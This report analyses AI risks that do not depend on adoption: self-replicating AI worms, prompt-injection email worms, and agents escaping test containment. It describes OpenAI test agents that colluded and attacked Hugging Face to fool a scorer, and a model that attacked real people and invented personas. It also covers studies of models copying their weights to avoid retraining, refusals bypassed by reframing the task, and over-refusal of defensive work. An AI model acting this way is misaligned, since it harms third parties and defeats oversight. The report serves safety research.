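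The available figures suggest that attackers are speeding up. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Better detection could account for some of the rise. Attacks on PHP, a programming language that many websites use, are weaker evidence. Hundreds of supposed attacks on two PHP flaws appeared within days of developers patching them on 21 October 2026, but Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated, so the total exaggerates the danger.

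AI can also help defenders, by finding flaws before attackers do or by writing patches. But a hospital that wants an AI security tool has to go through the same legal, purchasing and staffing steps that slowed firms' adoption of Copilot, while a criminal can start using AI the same day. Slow adoption therefore makes this harm worse, although it protects people from some of the harms described earlier.

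### The cryptography disclosure

Replacing encryption takes even more coordination than installing a patch. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had, while testing unreleased models, independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, users have to switch to different algorithms rather than fix the code for the existing ones.

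The US standards agency NIST has published suitable replacements in its standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say the new findings do not affect these standards, because the standards use different mathematics. The companies have told the US government what they found, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

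Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called on industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight large technology companies backed the faster upgrade and that one cryptography researcher called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

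Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to act but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. If he is right, only a few governments could currently use the weaknesses in attacks.

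Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, although they too advised businesses to switch quickly. However, two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, so a third laboratory might do the same. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

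Secrecy gives organisations time to switch algorithms before attackers learn the details. It also makes the switch harder to plan, because an organisation that does not know which algorithms are affected cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public, security specialists and policymakers have to work from "breadcrumbs" while the experts who know more have to keep quiet. Naming the algorithms without publishing the methods would help with planning, but it would also show other researchers where to look.

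An organisation cannot always switch to post-quantum encryption by itself, because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. A bank that upgrades its servers may have to keep the old encryption for customers with outdated phones. But a few large suppliers can make the change for many people. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. Equipment that nobody updates and software that an organisation wrote for itself will probably be the slowest to change.

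Delay may also be costly for information that has to stay secret for a long time. The mathematician Michele Mosca set out a simple test for quantum computers that applies to other ways of breaking encryption. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years the organisation needs to switch, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. The organisation is already too late if

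x + y > z

For example, a hospital might need to keep its records secret for 20 years and take four years to switch to new encryption. If an attacker could break the old encryption 15 years from now, some records would be at risk even if the hospital started switching today, because the attacker could copy the encrypted records now and read them later. Outsiders do not know whether the weaknesses found in 2026 would let an attacker do this, so they cannot estimate z from the announcement.

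### Why biological misuse is different

Biological weapons could also let one person or a small group harm many people who had refused AI. But making one would take much more than using a model. The makers would need materials, equipment, and enough practical skill to notice and correct a failed experiment. They might also have to order DNA from a company that checks the sequence and the customer. Suppliers, laboratory managers and colleagues can refuse or report a suspicious request without knowing that AI was involved.

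These obstacles limit how much AI can achieve by helping with any one step. Suppose an attempt must get past three independent obstacles and has a one in ten chance at each. One attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If AI doubled the chance at one obstacle, two in 1,000 would succeed, and if it doubled the chance at all three, eight would. Real obstacles are not independent, since a trained biologist with a well-equipped laboratory has an advantage at several of them. AI advice could therefore make more difference for someone who already has most of what they need.

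Experiments suggest that AI helps novices more with planning than with practical work, although the published results are for models from 2025. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. The trial was small, and participants did not have to make anything.

In a larger study of practical skill in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a later analysis of the pooled results, its estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times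 that of the other group, but the margin of error ran from moderately lower to more than double.

The study is good evidence that models of that period did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It provides little evidence about experienced scientists, and models have improved a lot since. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The announcement shows that some people have sought dangerous help, but not how much difference that help would have made.

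DNA screening also depends on adoption. Customers can try another supplier if one turns them away, so screening works best if every supplier does it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that screening software could miss harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most of them, but the fix protects the public only where suppliers install it.

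## Can AI systems copy themselves and spread without anyone choosing to run them?

In experiments published in 2026, researchers showed that AI agents can break into poorly protected computers, install a working AI model there and use the new copy to attack the next machine. Nobody approved the individual copies, so a harm that grew this way would be self-spreading. But people started all of these experiments, told the agents to spread, and gave them targets much easier to break into than a well-defended network.

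### What sustained spread requires

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights, the program that lets the model act as an agent, and the software that runs them.

One replica is not an outbreak. For the number of copies to keep growing, the agent and its descendants have to do five things.

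1. Reach a machine. The agent has to find a computer that it can break into and that can run a model, or at least pass requests to another machine that can.
2. Copy the weights. These files are large. One model used in the experiments below takes up about 119 gigabytes.
3. Run the weights. The agent has to install the right software on an unfamiliar machine and get the model to answer requests.
4. Repeat the process. The new copy has to break into another machine without help.
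5. Survive removal. On average, each copy has to make more than one further copy before somebody deletes it.

An agent can be good at every step and still often fail to complete the whole sequence. If it had an 80% chance at each of the first four steps, and the steps were independent, it would get through all four only 41% of the time. Early tests could not measure how often agents would complete the sequence because they scored the steps separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks covering obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The five leading models they tested could do many of the parts but posed no credible threat of self-replication.

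### Copying files on command

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process in 2024 and 2025. In one test, a model with 32 billion parameters made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

Copying files on command is easy, and backup programs do it more reliably than the Fudan model did. The model also had to get its copy running, which a backup program can't do. But the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in, and the test did not show copies spreading from machine to machine. Later experiments added those steps, so the Fudan results are now mainly of historical interest.

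### Adding a break-in

Air and colleagues ran their experiments for Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and published them in May 2026. In the basic version, they put two simulated machines on a closed network. One held an agent, and the other ran a website with a single planted flaw. They told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model there, with the software needed to use it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

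| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

The 81% figure shows that Opus 4.6 could install another company's model, not that it could copy itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT models on their own servers, so agents using those models had no access to their own weights. The researchers instead gave them the weights of a model from Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. The new copy was a weaker attacker than Opus 4.6, so if it had gone on to attack a similar machine, its expected success rate would have been closer to Qwen's 19% than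 to 81%.

The rates that exclude refusals are the better guide to what a determined person could start. The models refused inconsistently, and Air and colleagues could often get past a refusal by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. A criminal could do the same, or could retrain an open model not to refuse. Refusals matter more further along a chain, where nobody is there to reword the request and a copy that refuses makes no more copies. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of 114 runs at the second machine in a chain but in 327 of 421 runs at the third.

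The success rates rose quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in seven months. Rates for models from early 2026 therefore probably understate what current models can do.

In one test, an agent running Qwen3.6-27B spread across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started it once, on the Canadian machine, with a single set of instructions. It broke into the next machine, copied its own weights there and started the copy with the same instructions. That copy did the same to the third machine, and its copy to the fourth. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. The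 last copy was working and could have continued.

This chain covered the first four steps in order, with a model copying its own weights. But it was a single demonstration, and such chains may often fail. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, 9% of runs succeeded on the second machine and 6% on the third, even excluding refusals.

The agents also had a lot of help. Each had the address of the machine to attack. Each website had one simple flaw, lacked the extra protection that a company would normally add, and stored login details that real websites rarely expose. Every target had the powerful chips needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding machines with such chips that are reachable and weakly protected, but they did not test whether the agents could do this.

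### A week on a network of 33 machines

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described agents that had to find their own targets. Conventional worms carry attacks on a fixed set of flaws. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, so patched computers were safe from it. Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI agent could work out a different attack for each machine it encountered.

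The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, desktop computers and small internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

On average, the agents correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of the agent program on 20.4. An average run reached about five generations of copies, and two runs reached seven. The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%, and 73.8% matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws found. The paper's figure for machines that received a copy, 61.8%, is correct.

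The agents gained full control in only 44% of single attempts. When they failed, it was usually because they made mistakes in the code after choosing a sensible attack. But once several copies were running, another copy could try a different approach on a machine that had resisted the first. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates the danger to a machine's owner.

The agents also attacked three extra machines whose flaws became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to published descriptions of the flaws, they took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore not stop a worm like this the way it stopped WannaCry. Owners would have to patch new flaws as they became public, and many are slow to do so.

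The worm took about five days to reach half the network, while Slammer had spread worldwide in minutes. It was slower because an agent has to query its model hundreds of times for each target. The agents copied themselves repeatedly, but growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, without the acceleration that made earlier worms so damaging. A worm with plenty of targets should speed up as copies multiply. Perhaps 33 machines were too few for this to happen, since the agents took over the easy ones early and spent the rest of the week on the hard ones.

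Another limit is that in the main runs, the agents copied the agent program from machine to machine but not the model. The researchers had only 30 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this pool may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the full process, including setting up the model, succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers also wrote special tools to help the agents install copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

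Guan and colleagues expected that any safeguard within an agent's reach might fail, so they used controls outside the virtual machines to keep the network isolated. When an attack failed, agents sometimes rewrote their own code, and in some cases this got around security controls inside the test machines, but the outside controls held. The researchers also left out features that would help the worm hide, kept important details out of the paper and told the Canadian government about the work before publishing.

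### From GPU servers to television boxes

The experiments so far used models that ran on expensive GPUs, which few internet-facing machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether cheaper hardware would be enough. They suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

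They support the warning with three results. First, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Second, they ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a piece of it. The researchers divided up the model themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of 400 tokens took about 17 minutes. If an attack on one machine needed 300 such replies, the boxes would need about three and a half days to write them. That is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies would take days to double.

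The third experiment tested the copying itself. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and closed the network off from the outside. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the agent. The agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. The devices had an open connection that required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman say this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

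Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the first generation managed to set up a model 45% of the time and the most successful later generation 84%. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in a test without logins would still be some way from spreading through real homes.

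Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the warning altogether. He wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, the researchers had told them to spread, and the target machines let anyone in. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

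Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 never copied itself and that an open connection does not test whether a model can hack. The lack of agency matters less, because a criminal would also launch the program and tell it to spread, and the Code Red worm spread without any agency at all. The objection is stronger against the idea that a model might start spreading on its own initiative, since following an instruction to spread does not show that a model would do so without one.

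Other experiments supply some of what this one lacked, but their results can't simply be combined. Air and colleagues' agents did break into machines, but the models they copied needed a server with powerful GPUs. Guan and colleagues' agents spread to small devices, where the copies had to send their requests to GPUs elsewhere. None of these experiments had a small model break into a cheap device, run there and use it to attack the next device.

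*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) examines whether copies could evolve. Exact copies share their parent's weaknesses, but a population can adapt if copies differ slightly and the more successful ones leave more descendants. Hintze tested several ways for a model to reproduce, including copying its weights with small random changes and training a new model on the parent's output. Small models improved under selection and adapted to narrow niches. Selection also reduced the rate of random changes, and a language model, unlike any organism, can cut that rate to zero and so stop evolving. Leading models could write such small replicators, but Hintze found that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. The study concerns how models reproduce, so it adds little to the evidence on whether they could spread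 between other people's computers.

### Finding machines and surviving removal

The table compares the experiments by the first four steps, with copying and running the weights in one column.

| Experiment | Reached a machine | Copied and ran a model | Repeated from the new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Researchers gave it access | Yes, its own weights | Not shown |
| Air and colleagues | Yes, at an address it was given | Yes, but only the Qwen models copied their own weights | Yes, to three machines in a row |
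| Guan and colleagues | Yes, and found the machines itself | Only in a separate test | Yes, for up to seven generations |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes, but with no login to get past | Yes, a smaller model than the one in control | Only under direction from a separate server |

The table has no column for the fifth step, surviving removal, because these experiments provide almost no evidence about it. Guan and colleagues treated the network's owners as passive, so nobody tried to delete the worm, and Air and colleagues' targets had no active defences. In the growth equation given earlier, the copying rate was positive and the removal rate was zero, and any worm grows under those conditions.

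A rough calculation suggests how much the missing evidence matters. Suppose each copy attacks one machine an hour and survives for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. Suppose also that it succeeds against 6% of suitable machines, meaning those with a flaw it can use and enough computing power. That was the lowest success rate in the Palisade chain tests. If every machine it attacked were suitable, each copy would make about 14 new copies in its 240 hours, and the outbreak would grow rapidly. If only one machine in 100 were suitable, each copy would make 0.14 new copies on average, and the worm would soon die out. For the outbreak to grow, more than about 7% of the machines attacked would have to be suitable.

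These inputs are only illustrative. An agent could probably rule out most unsuitable machines in minutes, which would lower the 7%, while a company that expected such a worm might find copies within hours, which would raise it. But the example shows why a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring by itself, and why the supply of suitable machines may matter more. The experiments provide little evidence about that supply, because the researchers made every target suitable.

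As more organisations buy GPU servers to run AI models, a worm that needs such servers can spread to more machines. Adoption can also make the worm harder to notice. Defenders could in principle look for very large file transfers and heavy GPU use, but both are normal at a company that runs its own models. The owners of these servers still never choose to run the worm, but a company without GPUs is a less useful target for a large model, though it may still lose data or give the worm a route to other targets.

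If small models could spread between household devices, the worm would no longer depend on GPU servers. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. Working in groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model that Zhou and Freeman tested. The researchers estimate their combined computing power at only about 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. But the devices would be in ordinary homes, and many of their owners never install updates.

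Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders would struggle to stop such a worm, since no single machine would control the rest. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but they had no outbreak to test it on. A worm that takes days to double would, however, give defenders time to respond, which Slammer did not. Guan and colleagues' worm also left clear traces, although they chose not to hide it and expect that a criminal would. They recommend dividing networks into sections so that a copy in one cannot reach machines in another. In their test, every machine could reach every other, which they describe as a worst case.

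*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test that comes a little closer to including removal. Agents have to keep an AI service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down, and researchers can see whether the agents respond by making more copies of themselves. But an automated process that reclaims computing resources is much less of a threat to an agent than a security team looking for it.

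### Who starts the spread

Researchers started every experiment described so far. In the Palisade, Toronto-led and Anthropic worm trials, they also told the agent to spread. The results are therefore better evidence of what a person could deliberately set off than of what an AI system would do on its own initiative.

Starting a self-copying AI worm would not take a large organisation. The models and agent programs that completed the Palisade chain are free to download, and renting a GPU that can run the smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour. Because the weights are open, no developer could withdraw the model once an attack began. The person who started the worm could stop it no more easily than anyone else, unless they had built in a way to do so.

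An agent might also start copying itself without being told to. Air and colleagues review several studies. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their operators planned to replace them. In a third, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

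Researchers set up these situations to see whether they would provoke copying, so the percentages do not show how often copying would happen in normal use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. A closed model would also have to obtain its own weights before it could spread. An agent that only needed help with a task could install an open-weight model instead, as Opus 4.6 did when the researchers asked it to.

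The largest developers have given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Such rules would do little about a worm that used another company's open weights, but they do affect what developers test for in their own models.

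None of the experiments showed AI models spreading outside a laboratory. The Palisade chain came closest, since it ran on rented machines in four countries, but the researchers controlled all of them. A model could still have spread outside an experiment, because there are no central logs of open-weight models and a small outbreak on badly maintained devices could easily go unreported.

### Worms made of instructions

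A worm can also spread between AI agents without copying a model. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Cohen and two colleagues wrote a message that manipulated AI email assistants. An assistant that processed the message put the same instructions into emails it sent, and the recipients' assistants then did so too. The worm was only text, and it needed no weights or GPU of its own because each victim's assistant already had a model to run it.

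Such a worm is much smaller than one that carries 119 gigabytes of weights, and in principle it could spread as fast as assistants answer their email. But it can reach only people who already use an AI assistant. If only one person used AI, the worm could not spread to anyone else. By this report's test, the harm therefore depends on adoption, even though each new infection requires no further decision.

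Suppose an infected assistant writes to 20 people, and the instructions work on one in ten of the assistants that read them. If a share F of people have assistants that can read and send email without approval, each infection leads on average to

20 × 0.1 × F = 2F

new ones. The worm grows only if F is above 50%. With F at 75%, each infection causes 1.5 more, and the worm spreads. With half as many users, each causes 0.75, and it dies out. Halving adoption would only delay the loss of clerical jobs in the Bass model, but here it would prevent the outbreak.

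F should be measured among people who write to each other. If a company gives the same assistant to all its staff, F inside the company is close to 100%, even if hardly anyone outside uses one. How much people delegate to their assistants matters as much as how many people use them. Only assistants that can send email by themselves should count towards F, because a user who has to send each drafted reply has a chance to notice the strange text.

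People who use the same assistant are likely to share its weaknesses, but the assistant's supplier can change it for everyone at once or switch off its ability to send email. No supplier can do this to a worm that carries its own open-weight model.

Guan and colleagues note that an AI worm might combine the two methods by stealing its victims' keys for commercial AI services and using those services as well as its own model. They kept their own worm from stealing keys to show that it could work without them. With stolen keys, a worm could use better models and would need to find fewer GPUs. If providers cancelled the keys, copies with their own model weights would keep running.

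## Can a developer's own systems do harm before anyone else adopts them?

A developer can use a new AI model long before anyone else can. At that stage the model has passed only two of the six decision points described earlier, training and internal use, and the developer controls both. Its staff decide how many copies to run, what the copies can access, which safeguards to switch on and when to stop. Customers may not know the model exists, and most regulators have not been consulted, though some recent laws cover internal use.

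Harm from a developer's internal use of AI follows a single-actor pathway, because it could happen even if every other organisation refused to use AI. In 2025 METR warned about harm that internal use might cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of cybersecurity tests using ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The round launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is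 chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to attack anyone. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, which it did not do. Their main aim in the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

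The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services.

The technical report describes several human decisions that made the attack possible.

- Staff switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities.
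- They gave the agents access to an internal service for installing software. The agents used it to exchange messages and, through flaws that nobody had known about, to reach the internet.
- In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Agents were still using the message board in early July.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
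- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to stop before the attack began. Its incident responders did not know how much the agents were communicating, which may explain why they treated the July crash as a problem they had fixed.

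Hugging Face had no say in any of this, but it detected and contained the intrusion on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement three days later, about a week after the attack ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate.

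Safeguards also hindered the defenders. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused much of the work on safety grounds, so the team switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. The attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5%, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). A rule that required testing only before public release would therefore not have applied to the prototype.

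Internal use can also be more dangerous than release. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in showing that its products were safe, but a model plausibly does more damage with its safeguards off.

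The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is therefore fairly strong, but the list of human decisions depends on OpenAI's own account.

### A test by a public body

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident. AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for dangerous abilities before they reach the public. It does not develop the models, so its tests are not strictly internal use, but the people its agents targeted had no more say than Hugging Face did.

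AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

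OpenAI's agents had to break through controls to reach the internet, but AISI gave its agents access deliberately so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which Anthropic and OpenAI allow it to do as a trusted testing partner. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

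AISI had accepted the risk of internet access when models were less capable, and it concedes that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. It also had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. The harmful activity had started on 25 July, so the agents had about three days to act, although AISI still responded much faster than OpenAI had.

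The maintainer, the people who used the software and others the agent contacted directly were at risk. None of them had agreed to take part in a test. The maintainer could at least reject the code, but first had to recognise an attack that nobody had warned the project about. AISI says in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

More testing of this kind should make released models safer, but each organisation that runs such tests could have an accident, so the chance of at least one accident rises with the number of testers. This is a reason to improve containment rather than reduce testing, since fewer tests would leave more of the models' dangerous abilities undiscovered.

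Testers cannot count on a model to recognise when its targets are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the AISI test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. In its own account of that work, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

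Sometimes nobody decides to take the risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That total is a poor basis for estimating the risk, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and far fewer came from cybersecurity tests.

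### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can stop using its own systems internally without persuading anyone outside the company. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

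OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

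The autumn pause shows that one company can halt its most advanced work within days, faster than any campaign could change the minds of thousands of employers. It also shows that the repairs after July had not fully solved the problem. The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In July, noticing that something was wrong was the slow part, so better monitoring probably matters more than a faster switch.

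Pausing also has disadvantages. OpenAI said the controls it introduced in July would slow its research. A developer that stops while its competitors continue is in the same position as the insurer that refuses AI when others don't, and it may be tempted to pause less readily next time. Stopping also works only while the agents are on machines the developer controls. If an agent had installed a working copy of itself elsewhere and that copy had kept spreading, the pathway would have become self-spreading, and OpenAI could not have ended it by closing the test.

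### When AI helps to build AI

Developers also use their models to do AI research. An AI system that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can help produce a better model, which can then help produce the next one. This process, which developers call recursive self-improvement, does not require anyone outside the laboratory to adopt the AI.

Developers of self-driving cars had to expand their road tests slowly for safety, but an AI laboratory can test a new training method on its own computers without a buyer, a permit or a change in how anyone else works. AI capability could therefore rise quickly even if adoption in the rest of the economy did not increase.

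A more capable model does harm only if someone steals, misuses or releases it, or if it acts against its developer's intentions, as the prototype did in July. But faster research would leave everyone else less time to prepare. The hospital in the earlier example needed four years to replace its encryption. If AI research doubled its pace, attackers would have gained what used to be eight years' worth of progress by the time the hospital finished. Some scenarios in which AI systems seize power also start with automated research.

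The developers' own evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

This was despite heavy use of AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If writing code had been the main bottleneck in research, research should have sped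 up somewhat, although better tools may take time to show up in finished models.

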